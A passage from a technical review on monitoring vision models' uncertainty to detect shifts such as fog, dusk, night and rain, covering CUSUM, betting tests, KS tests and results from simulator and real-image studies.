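In the fog example, clear-air uncertainty had a mean of 0.30 metres and a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose the averages for different roads have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the frames within a drive have one of 0.03 (0.04² + 0.03² = 0.05²). The average over a foggy drive is 0.35. About 11 percent of clear drives on new roads would have an average at least that high, even with 950 frames each, because averaging more frames reduces the effect of variation within a drive but not the differences between roads.

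Four foggy drives on four different roads would be much better evidence, because the chance that four clear drives have a combined average this high is below 1 percent. Each drive therefore counts as one observation, so an experiment that compares 10,000 frames from one clear drive with 10,000 from one foggy drive has only one observation of each kind of weather.

Matching the routes makes it much easier to separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the road. If the reference set contains clear-weather drives on the same road, the road affects both sides of the comparison and its effect cancels out. Suppose the average uncertainty of repeated clear-weather drives on one road has a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. A rise of 0.05 metres is then about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two drives. Simulators make such comparisons easy because they can replay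 a route with only the weather changed. On public roads, developers can match short stretches by position, but a road with no clear-weather recordings has no matched reference.

### CUSUM

A sliding window discards everything older than its first frame. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, accumulates evidence for as long as the evidence points towards a shift. The monitor first standardises each uncertainty value by subtracting the reference mean and dividing by the reference standard deviation. It then updates a running total:

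C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the standardised value and k is an allowance, usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. The alarm goes off when C exceeds a level h. In the fog example, z averages 0 in clear air and 1 in fog, so with k = 0.5 the total tends to fall in clear air and rise in fog.

| Conditions | Uncertainty | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.31 m | 0.2 | 0 |
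| Clear | 0.28 m | −0.4 | 0 |
| Fog | 0.36 m | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Fog | 0.38 m | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Fog | 0.33 m | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Fog | 0.40 m | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Because the total can't fall below zero, an hour of clear weather doesn't build up a deficit that fog must first make good.

A standard approximation gives the average time to an alarm when the values are independent and normally distributed and the reference mean and standard deviation are correct. If the monitor uses one value per second and h = 5, it detects the fog after about 10 seconds and raises a false alarm about every 16 minutes of clear driving. With h = 10, the detection delay doubles to 20 seconds, but false alarms are about 39 hours apart. False alarms are more frequent in correlated video because high values arrive in runs and push the total up faster.

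Simulation can replace the formula. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitored language models that choose from a list of options, and set each alarm level so that no more than 5 percent of 200 simulated streams without a shift would trigger it. On fresh streams without a shift, the detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 2 to 10 percent and averaged about 5 percent. The paper calls the calibration somewhat optimistic because several detectors exceeded the target. For video, a realistic simulation would have to resample whole drives or long blocks.

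In their results, CUSUM and a sliding KS test on the same risk score both detected at least 96 percent of the shifts when every item after the change came from a new subject area or involved requests that often fitted none of the options. CUSUM took an average of 2 to 13 items to detect a shift, and the KS test took 10 to 16.

The choice of score made a much bigger difference. CUSUM on the model's highest probability detected 98 percent of shifts to new subject areas with a small model and 97 percent with a larger one. CUSUM on entropy detected 33 and 6 percent, although both scores come from the same list of probabilities. This may be because Saeed and colleagues normalised the entropy. If they divided it by its maximum, which grows with the number of options, a question with 77 options could get a low score even when the model was unsure. A vision model with a fixed set of classes wouldn't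 have this problem, but a monitor's designers should still test more than one score.

### Betting against the reference distribution

A betting test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the monitor checks after every value and never stops. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, built one for the entropy of an image classifier. It works as follows:

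1. Calculate the entropies of held-out images from the training conditions. Let F(z) be the share of these that are at most z.
2. For each new image with entropy z, calculate u = F(z). Without a shift, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.
3. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiply it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each image. The stake ε lies between −2 and 2, and the monitor must choose it before it processes the image.
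4. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 100.

A positive ε is a bet that entropy has risen, and a negative ε is a bet that it has fallen. Without a shift, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the game is fair and the wealth is what mathematicians call a martingale. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that the probability of such wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent, and the probability of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent.

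With ε fixed at 1, the six values from the CUSUM example give:

| Conditions | u | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.58 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Clear | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Fog | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| Fog | 0.73 | 1.23 | 2.24 |
| Fog | 0.98 | 1.48 | 3.30 |

If the fog is there from the start, wealth typically reaches 100 after about 22 values. Detection is much slower after a long clear spell, because a fixed stake gradually reduces wealth in a fair game. After ten clear minutes at one value per second, wealth would typically be about two trillionths, and the fog would take two and a half minutes to trigger the alarm.

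Bar and colleagues reduce this loss by learning the stake from past values, so it stays near zero until entropy starts to change. Another remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, much as CUSUM does. The 1 percent limit then no longer holds, and an alarm level of 100 guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 values.

In one test, a slight change in brightness raised the wealth as high as 10^200, while on ordinary photographs it stayed below 1. The stream had at most 37,500 images, so the wealth grew by at least 1.2 percent per image on average. At that rate it would pass 100 within about 375 images. Such a high wealth is strong evidence that the distribution changed, but it does not mean that the change was large or harmful.

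The bet concerns only the average of u. If fog made the model more uncertain about some images and less uncertain about others, so that the average stayed at 0.5, the multiplier would still average 1 and the test would have no power. Bar and colleagues also note that label shift alone can trigger the alarm.

The 1 percent limit depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet on the road:

- F must be the true distribution for the training conditions, but developers can only estimate it. With 500 held-out images, the average of u in clear weather would typically be off by about 0.013. A well-chosen stake could exploit even that small error and reach 100 after about 4,600 values, or 77 minutes at one per second. The reference set therefore has to be large compared with the stream.
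- Past values must not help to predict whether the next u will be above or below 0.5. Bar and colleagues assume independent entropies, and their streams consisted of separate photographs. In video, a high value usually follows another high value, so a monitor that learns its stake can win in perfectly clear weather.

Continuous monitoring is therefore safe only if the values meet the test's assumptions. Thinning the values reduces their correlation, and taking one value per drive avoids correlation within a drive altogether.

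### Day-to-night taxiing in 2022

Luo and colleagues had already used one image per run in their 2022 experiment with a simulated taxiing aircraft. Their monitor trained a small network to predict which of two images, one from earlier runs and one new, was more recent, and did not use uncertainty. Without a shift, any network would be right half the time. The monitor multiplied its wealth by 1.46 after a correct prediction and by 0.54 after a wrong one, and raised the alarm when its wealth reached 100.

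The experiment used 1,000 taxi runs recorded in the X-Plane flight simulator at different times of day and in varied weather. Morning and afternoon runs served as the reference, and the monitor then received the evening runs in order. The table compares the monitor with an older betting method based on each image's distance to its nearest neighbours, both in its original form and with features from a pretrained network. Each method had 100 trials.

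| Method | Average evening runs before the alarm | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the more recent image | 14.45 | 0 |
| Distances between network features | 37.44 | 1 |
| Distances between images | 161.18 | 34 |

It takes at least 13 correct guesses in a row to grow the wealth from 1 to 100, so an average of 14.45 is close to the fastest this test could be. The test raised false alarms in two of 300 trials without a shift (0.67 percent), within the guaranteed limit of 1 percent.

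The guarantee requires exchangeable runs. Luo and colleagues used one image per run because frames from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. Ordinary daily changes can also break exchangeability. If a monitor receives a normal day's runs in time order, the light changes steadily from one run to the next, and the network may learn that pattern.

Each step in these results is a whole taxi run, so a single aircraft would need 14 or 15 evening runs before the alarm. Luo and colleagues intended the method for gradual changes over many runs, not for emergencies within one. They suggest that a fleet could detect a faster change, because aircraft taxiing at the same time would each supply a run.

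## What fog, dusk and night do to uncertainty in tests

A monitor based on uncertainty, unlike Luo and colleagues' day-to-night monitor, depends on how much the model's uncertainty changes in each new condition and whether its errors grow at the same time. The 2019 runway experiment included plots of uncertainty for fog and dusk but no error figures for either. Other researchers have since tested aircraft, cars and drones, but few measured both uncertainty and error.

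### Time of day on a simulated runway

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) worked on the same taxiing task in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. Their network estimates the aircraft's heading as well as its cross-track error. They trained it on X-Plane simulator images, all recorded at 9am in clear weather, and tested it under cloud, in the afternoon and in the evening, but not in fog.

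The uncertainty score, SCOD, needs only one trained network. For each image, it calculates how the output would change if each of the network's 11 million weights changed slightly. The training images constrain some combinations of weights but not others, and the score is high if the unconstrained combinations strongly affect the output for the new image. A faster version uses only the last 15 percent of the network's layers.

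The table gives the AUC for telling shifted images from clear-morning ones. Local ensembles are an older method that also works with a single network.

| Method | AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD, whole network | 0.995 | 18 ms |
| SCOD, last layers | 1.000 | 7 ms |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.000 | 31 ms |
| Local ensembles | 0.842 | 14 ms |

An AUC of 1.000 means that practically every shifted image scored higher than every clear-morning image. A threshold on single images would be enough to detect such a shift, without comparing distributions.

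Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the scores distinguished images on which the network made a large error from the rest. They used images from the morning and afternoon of a clear day. The afternoon images were still brightly lit, but some had shadows, which had caused TaxiNet's afternoon failures. SCOD and the ensemble both came close to a perfect AUC.

This is good evidence that uncertainty can detect a harmful shift that a person might overlook, but weaker evidence that it tracks error image by image. If nearly all the large errors occurred in the afternoon, a score that merely recognised afternoon images would also predict them very well. Repeating the test on afternoon images alone would show whether uncertainty tracks error or only distinguishes afternoon images from the rest.

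### Real photographs of streets at night

Beckersjürgen's master's thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Object Detection* (University of Groningen, 2019), tested a network that finds cars, people and other road users in photographs. The training set contained about 42,000 real images from in-car cameras in the United States, taken during the day or at dawn or dusk. The shifted images came from the same collection but were taken at night.

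At night, the network's mean average precision, an accuracy measure for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.488 to 0.408. The drop was much larger for motorcycles (0.453 to 0.222) than for cars (0.702 to 0.644).

Beckersjürgen then measured the KS distance between the day and night distributions of three scores: the network's confidence in each detection, the variance of that confidence over 30 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and an adjusted variance. Dropout variance tends to be largest for detections with a confidence near 0.5, whatever the light, so a variance that is ordinary at that confidence may be exceptional at 0.95. The adjustment therefore compares each detection only with others of similar confidence.

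| Score | Dropout near the output | Dropout in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.181–0.183 | 0.181 |
| Dropout variance | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001 |
| Adjusted dropout variance | 0.253–0.357 | 0.054–0.075 |

The unadjusted variance hardly changed, even though accuracy had clearly fallen. With an unlimited reference set, the critical KS value drops to 0.357 at about 15 independent detections in the deployment window, to 0.18 at about 55, and to 0.001 at nearly two million. A monitor based on plain dropout variance would therefore have missed nightfall, whereas one using the adjusted variance from the same passes could have detected it within a few images. Detections in one image share the same light and scene, so they are not independent, and a real monitor would need more of them.

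The thesis does not show how dusk affects uncertainty, because the training set included dusk images. Beckersjürgen kept them in so that night would be related to the training conditions rather than completely different from them. A network trained only on midday images would probably show a larger change in uncertainty at night.

### Average shifts and separable distributions

The runway and street results look very different, partly because they use different measures. Assuming that the scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads puts the results on one scale. Real scores will not fit this assumption exactly, so the last two columns are approximate.

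| Test | Reported result | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Inputs flagged singly at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, ensemble or last-layer SCOD | AUC 1.000 | at least 4.7 | over 99% |
| Runway, local ensembles | AUC 0.842 | 1.4 | 41% |
| Night streets, best adjusted variance | KS 0.357 | 0.9 | 24% |
| Night streets, confidence | KS 0.18 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Night streets, plain dropout variance | KS 0.001 | 0.0 | 5% |

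The best scores separate the two conditions almost completely on the runway. On night streets, even the best score shifts only on average, and three quarters of the night detections have scores that would be ordinary in daytime. Comparing distributions is worth the extra delay when scores overlap this much.

The difference probably comes more from the reference images than from night being a mild change. Images of one runway at 9am in clear weather look much alike, so the reference distribution can be narrow and any change stands out. The daytime street photographs come from several cities and motorways, and many are blurred or have glare or raindrops on the windscreen, so their uncertainty already varies widely. The runway scores also describe whole images, whereas the street scores describe single detections.

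### Dusk and rain in a driving simulator

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to assign each pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road, car or sky. They trained it on midday images from the CARLA driving simulator, then gradually lowered the sun from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon. In a separate series, they increased the rain in four steps. The routes and surrounding objects stayed the same.

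They measured whether wrongly labelled pixels had higher uncertainty than correctly labelled ones, pooling all levels of shift, but did not report how far the uncertainty distribution moved. They ran the same test on real street photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. The table shows the AUC for both tests, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Estimator | Artificially corrupted photographs | Simulated sun and rain |
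|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |

MIR and DDU measure how unusual the network's internal features are, without considering its prediction. Postels and colleagues argue that these features also contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. They also state that SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier, consistently outperforms softmax entropy. It does on the corrupted photographs, but in the simulator the two are practically tied, with softmax entropy ahead by 0.001.

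In the simulator, DDU did worse than guessing at finding wrong pixels. Either its score did not rise steadily as the light faded, or it was markedly lower on wrong pixels than on correct ones. A score that rose on every pixel at dusk, right or wrong, would be ideal for detecting dusk, though useless for finding errors at any one light level. Even so, it should have beaten guessing in this test, because the results pool all light levels and errors are more common in the dark.

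Softmax entropy performs well overall but fails badly in the darkest scenes. In example images with the sun 5 degrees below the horizon, the networks labelled the whole sky as a building, and the softmax network was the most confident in this error. It was uncertain mainly along the edges of objects, while dropout, SNGP and MIR gave higher uncertainty to the wrongly labelled areas. A monitor that averaged softmax entropy over the image could therefore underestimate how much the network was getting wrong.

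An earlier experiment in the same simulator shows how badly rain can affect steering. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained networks on clear noon images and estimated the probability that each would take a car safely through a roundabout. They compared three ways of approximating a Bayesian neural network:

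| Method | Probability of a safe run, all weathers |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

Only the dropout network had a perfect record in the weather it was trained in. Its safety was 0.87 across the other conditions tested, including dimmer afternoon light, but fell to 0.58 when rainy runs were included. This drop would result if a third of the runs were in rain and all of those failed.

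These figures describe driving errors. Michelmore and colleagues did not report how the networks' uncertainty changed in rain, so the experiment shows that the shift was harmful but not that a monitor would have detected it. It also shows that adding an uncertainty estimate to a network does not make its steering safer unless something acts on the estimate.

### Fog, rain and snow

Much of the published evidence on bad weather combines fog with other conditions. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides 10,413 synthetic street images for studying uncertainty. The training images show normal weather, and the test sets add fog, rain or snow at medium or high intensity. A third of the images in every set are night scenes, so the collection cannot isolate the effect of darkness.

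The table gives results for two network designs that label pixels, DeepLab v3+ and SegFormer. The first figure in each cell is accuracy, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions. The second is the calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct.

| Network and estimator | Normal weather | Medium intensity | High intensity |
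|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, dropout | 65%, 0.02 | 42%, 0.26 | 28%, 0.38 |
| DeepLab, ensemble | 70%, 0.01 | 43%, 0.24 | 24%, 0.45 |
| SegFormer, dropout | 69%, 0.01 | 45%, 0.08 | 27%, 0.16 |
| SegFormer, ensemble | 70%, 0.01 | 49%, 0.08 | 32%, 0.32 |

Calibration error was 13 to 35 times as large in the worst weather as in normal weather, almost certainly because confidence fell much less than accuracy. At medium intensity, the network design mattered more than the uncertainty estimator. SegFormer's calibration error there was about a third of DeepLab's, although its accuracy was only slightly better.

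A shift can be detectable even when the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a network classifies 95 percent of pixels correctly in clear weather, with an average confidence of 95 percent. If fog reduces its accuracy to 40 percent and its confidence to 75 percent, the calibration error is large, at 0.35. Yet the drop in confidence could be easy to detect with a two-sample test. A monitor that compares distributions needs the uncertainty to change, but the change can be too small to reflect the true increase in errors.

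Bad weather also made it harder to pick out unfamiliar objects, such as bears and rubbish bags, by their uncertainty. For a plain DeepLab network, the AUC fell from 0.86 in normal weather to 0.63 at medium intensity and 0.60 at high intensity. For SegFormer with dropout, it fell from 0.88 to 0.77 and 0.70. This may be because bad weather also raises uncertainty over ordinary parts of the scene, so unfamiliar objects stand out less. If so, the rise in uncertainty that helps a monitor detect fog also makes an uncertainty threshold less reliable for detecting single objects.

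In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) tested fog and rain separately. They cut single objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, out of real traffic photographs and trained networks to name each object and predict its bounding box. The shifted sets included real bad weather as well as simulated rain and fog.

Heavy rain harmed the naming of objects more than locating them, and heavy fog did the opposite. In heavy rain, naming accuracy could fall below 80 percent and box coordinates could be off by more than 10 pixels on average. Dropout worked best in the layers that process visual features for rain, and in the last layers for fog. Diet and colleagues explain that rain distorts features across the image, whereas fog affects the representation of the object as a whole.

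A dropout monitor tuned on simulated rain might therefore respond poorly to fog. The choice also depends on the task. Diet and colleagues found that placing dropout only after the main image-processing layers, which takes little computation, worked well for classifying objects in every kind of shift but not for locating them. Steering and estimating cross-track error are regression tasks, like locating an object, so results from classifiers may not carry over to them.

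*DrIFT* (Dadboud, Azad and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of images for training networks that help drones spot other drones in the air. It includes real images from different seasons, but all its bad weather is simulated because drones cannot easily fly in it. To measure uncertainty, the researchers run the detector several times with dropout, map the confidence of every detection across the image, and measure how much the map varies between runs. They report that this captures changes in conditions better than the older method of matching boxes from different runs.

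This measure could fail if fog hides a drone so completely that the detector misses it in every run. Pixels outside every detected box count as background, so the map would not vary there between runs. The uncertainty around the hidden drone could then be lower than around a clearly visible one, which is another reason to use a two-sided score.

### Snow, night and cars leaving the road

The study by Grewal and colleagues comes closest to measuring what a vehicle's operator cares about. They checked whether uncertainty rose above its sunny-weather threshold before each failure, such as a car leaving the road. They tested their sunny-weather steering networks in simulated conditions that included snow, by day and at night, and also tested networks with deliberately introduced faults. The data covered more than 70 simulations and over 250 failures.

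Both dropout and ensembles warned of a large share of the failures several seconds ahead. Ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. The best configuration had an F3 score of 94 percent. This score combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives much more weight to the share detected. If there are no false alarms, a score of 94 percent means that about 93 percent of the failures were detected. The uncertainty methods also detected 6 to 15 percent more failures than two earlier monitors, one that measures how well a second network can reconstruct the camera image and one that uses maps of the steering network's attention.

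These results link uncertainty to harm more directly than any measurement of pixel labels does. However, the main figures combine failures caused by unfamiliar conditions with failures caused by the introduced faults, so they do not measure how well the method works specifically in snow or at night.

Some findings on dropout conflict. Dropout variance was useful in Grewal and colleagues' simulator, but in its plain form it was useless on Beckersjürgen's night streets. In Postels and colleagues' tests, it did better than softmax entropy on artificial corruptions but worse under simulated sun and rain. The position of the dropout layers could explain part of the disagreement. Grewal and colleagues put one between each pair of layers in the steering network, whereas Beckersjürgen added dropout only to selected parts of a much larger detector and found that the choice of parts made a great difference.

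The models' outputs also differ. A steering angle has no built-in confidence, so dropout variance adds new information, whereas an object detector already outputs a confidence, and its dropout variance depends heavily on that number. Ensembles performed more consistently than dropout. They did best or nearly best on the runway, in the driving simulator and in Postels and colleagues' simulated light. Their weakest results were in Franchi and colleagues' heavy weather, where they were less well calibrated than dropout.

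### Simulated and real conditions

Most of these measurements come from simulators, which can replay a route in new weather, supply the correct answer for every image, and increase the rain in exact steps. Franchi and colleagues point out that researchers often recorded real images of bad weather in different places from the clear ones, which confounds weather with place. Some newer collections avoid this by including photos of the same locations in both conditions.

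In simulated weather, a network may respond to how the simulator draws fog rather than to fog itself. Franchi and colleagues reduced this risk by modelling how light travels through the air and simulating every raindrop. It is still unclear how far results from simulated weather carry over to real weather. Diet and colleagues cite research on image classifiers that found little or no correlation between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones. That research concerned accuracy, but if uncertainty behaves the same way, the ranking of estimators in a simulated test may not hold on a real road.

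At least one direct measurement for night used real photographs, and the separation was much smaller than on the simulated runway. The curves from the 2019 experiment show the distribution under fog most clearly, but they come from a simulator, and Diet and colleagues' fog was also simulated. The claim that fog shifts a vision model's uncertainty is therefore plausible, but it has less support from real images than the claim about night.

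A real camera at dusk can lengthen its exposure and brighten the picture, an effect that simulators can leave out. Asaadi and colleagues captured their runway images from a computer screen. With a real camera, the uncertainty distribution at dusk depends on the camera's settings as well as on the light. Kristoffersson Lind notes that most cameras have between five and ten adjustable settings, and has a robot choose settings that lower its vision network's uncertainty. A reference set recorded with one exposure policy may not suit the same car after an update changes that policy. If the camera adapts well, the monitor could also miss the onset of dusk until the camera can't increase its exposure any further.

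## Shifts that uncertainty misses, and other signals

In most of the tests so far, bad weather or poor light raised the model's uncertainty. But uncertainty can fall as conditions get worse, or stay the same while the images and the errors change. A monitor that checks only for a rise will miss these shifts.

### Growing confidence far from the data

Take a classifier that decides whether a car is left or right of the lane centre. It reduces each image to one number x, and its probability for "right" is

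p = s(2x), where s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

If every training image had an x between −1 and 1, the larger values in this table are extrapolations. Entropy is in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

| x | Probability of "right" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.025 |

An image at x = 3 is far outside the training data, yet its entropy is about a twentieth of the entropy at the edge of those data. The model learned the slope of the line 2x from data between −1 and 1, and nothing makes the line level off outside that range.

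Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, in almost every direction, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to distance, and softmax turns them into a probability approaching 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not prevent this.

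Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Still, multiplying every pixel by the same factor above one moves an image straight away from the origin, much as a longer exposure does until the picture turns white. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, halving every pixel value halves every score. If dusk halved the pixel values, the entropy of a prediction would rise from 0.13 bits to 0.53, whereas glare that increased them by half would lower it to 0.025. Real networks have offsets, so their response is less regular, but worse light does not necessarily raise their entropy.

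The variance of a Gaussian process with the kernel from the runway experiment returns to its prior value far from the training inputs, whereas a regression network's learned variance has no prior value to return to and can shrink outside the training range.

Even when regression uncertainty grows, it may grow too little. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including one with a type of engine fault missing from the training data. Under the hardest shifts, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage (the share of true values inside the predicted intervals) of between 40 and 75 percent. On familiar data, coverage was at least 94.6 percent for the methods based on conformal prediction, which calibrates intervals on held-out examples. A method's improvement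 on familiar validation data hardly predicted its benefit under hard shift (a rank correlation of 0.04), so developers can't choose an estimator for shifted data by testing it only on familiar data.

### New images with familiar features

Asaadi and colleagues worried that their Gaussian process would stay confident about a new image if the network's intermediate values, or features, resembled those of familiar images. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem and gives a simple example of feature collapse, in which different inputs end up with similar features. An unconstrained network squashed a plane containing two clusters of points onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

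They then trained classifiers on small photographs of objects and tested whether uncertainty distinguished these from photographs of house numbers. One method classified the objects with 93.6 percent accuracy, but its AUC for telling the two kinds of photograph apart was 0.498, no better than guessing. With a constraint that roughly preserves distances between inputs, the AUC was 0.959. A second method's AUC rose from 0.876 to 0.958 with the constraint. The constrained versions also used a different network design, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

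These methods train the network and the Gaussian process together, and the training objective encourages collapse because it includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of the kernel matrix. For two images whose errors have correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², ignoring noise. This is 0.75 at r = 0.5 and 0.02 at r = 0.99, so moving the images' features closer together reduces the penalty.

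Asaadi and colleagues fitted their Gaussian process to a network they had already trained, which removes that pressure. But ordinary training also does nothing to preserve features the task doesn't require. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a score based on distance between features had an AUC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs. A network trained to estimate cross-track error from images taken at noon could discard the features of fog in the same way. Compressing the features adds to the risk, as van Amersfoort and colleagues warn about their second method, which reduced each image to 25 numbers.

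Spectral normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, both reduce collapse, and SNGP combines them. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. It also reports that requiring a network to be able to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, and that keeping irrelevant information, such as the colour of a digit, can reduce accuracy on shifted data.

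SNGP can also miss unfamiliar inputs when its training set is large. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on a simple curve with a gap in the data. With 1,000 training points, its uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty where there were data. SNGP has a fixed number of features, so more training data reduces the variance for nearly every combination of them, including combinations typical of unfamiliar inputs. An SNGP model trained on a very large driving dataset could therefore be less sensitive to fog than small experiments suggest.

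### Opposite changes in one stream

Pooling can hide a shift even when uncertainty changes on every road, because increases on some roads can partly offset decreases on others. This partial cancellation is less unlikely than the exact swap between two kinds of scene in the earlier tunnel example.

Suppose half the images come from country roads, where the daytime uncertainty follows N(0.25, 0.05²), and half from city streets, where it follows N(0.35, 0.05²). At dusk the country roads become harder to read, while the city streets become easier because darkness hides some of the clutter. Both distributions move to N(0.30, 0.05²). The pooled average is 0.30 before and after, so a test that compares averages cannot detect the shift.

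A KS test can still detect that the pooled distribution has become narrower, but the distance is only 0.10. With an unlimited reference set, the critical value falls to that level at about 170 independent images. With separate references for country and city roads, the distance would be 0.38 for each, and the test would need about 15 images of each kind. The developers would have to choose that grouping in advance, perhaps from a map. Grouping by predicted steering angle would not help here, because both kinds of road have straights and bends.

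### Falling entropy in business data

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) describes a clear case of uncertainty falling while a model fails. The models were built from decision trees and used business records rather than images. They filled in fields of supply-chain orders, such as the payment terms. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on orders from after July 2020.

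Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers, sized here so that it should contain the right one 90 percent of the time. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer.

| Field to predict | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Change in average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | −1.979 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | −0.746 |
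| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | −1.274 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.469 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.181 |
| Delivery terms (whole order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | +0.364 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.032 |

Entropy fell in all three tasks that lost more than 70 percentage points of coverage and rose in four others. Lee gives no entropy figure for the eighth task, which lost 11 points. Someone who expected failure to raise entropy would have worried most about shipping points and least about payment terms.

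In each of the three failed tasks, a single input accounted for about half of the model's reliance on its inputs. For shipping condition and sales group, that input was the document number, and only about 2 percent of its values appeared in both the training and test periods. A decision tree sends every number above its highest threshold down the same branch, which is probably how new document numbers produced confident but arbitrary answers. Greater confidence also shrinks the prediction sets, so misplaced confidence reduces coverage.

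It is unclear how often this happens in vision. Lee's measure of reliance on one input predicted failures much less well for a neural network than for the main tree-based model. But a vision model can also be confident and wrong under shift, as when Postels and colleagues' softmax network confidently labelled a dark sky as a building.

A two-sided comparison detects a fall in entropy as readily as a rise, but several of the monitors described earlier are one-sided. Asaadi and colleagues' threshold, Grewal and colleagues' highest score and Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector all respond only to higher uncertainty. Making a test two-sided reduces its sensitivity only slightly. With ten independent images and a shift of one standard deviation, a two-sided test of the mean at the 5 percent level would detect 88 percent of shifts, compared with 94 percent for a one-sided test.

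But a two-sided alarm does not tell the operator how serious the shift is. Entropy can also fall because the road has fresh markings and gentle bends, so an alarm for every fall would sometimes go off on the easiest stretches of a drive. Lee also ran three standard tests for any change in the data. They detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results correlated at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. A two-sided KS test on the conformal scores, which require the true answers, also rejected equality for every task. Its largest distance, 0.994, was for the sales office, where coverage fell by only 0.1 points. The average score was 1.00 in both periods, so a tiny but consistent change brought the KS distance close to its maximum.

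Nor can a two-sided test help when uncertainty does not change at all, as with complete feature collapse.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues object to any use of a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. The uncertainty is about which known label is right, whereas a detector needs to determine whether the input came from another distribution. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about a familiar image that has several plausible labels, and confident about an unfamiliar one that looks like a clear example of a known class.

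They demonstrate both cases with networks trained on ImageNet. Familiar photographs containing several objects had much higher uncertainty than other familiar images, and the AUC for telling them from images of unknown classes was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures had no higher uncertainty than ordinary photographs, and every score detected them at close to chance level. Across 14 networks, common scores missed on average more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images at a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar ones. *Position* (2026), which cites this work, likewise concludes that predictive uncertainty does not separate ambiguity within the training domain from doubt about whether an input belongs to it.

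These results are for single images. Comparing groups of images overcomes part of the problem. The reference set already contains the usual proportion of ambiguous images. If a score misses 60 percent of unfamiliar images, a window of 50 such images would contain about 20 flagged values, compared with two or three in a normal window. Even an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between two normal distributions, which a one-sided test of the mean on 50 independent images would detect about 80 percent of the time. A larger window would not help with the striped textures, because their scores have the same distribution as the reference set's.

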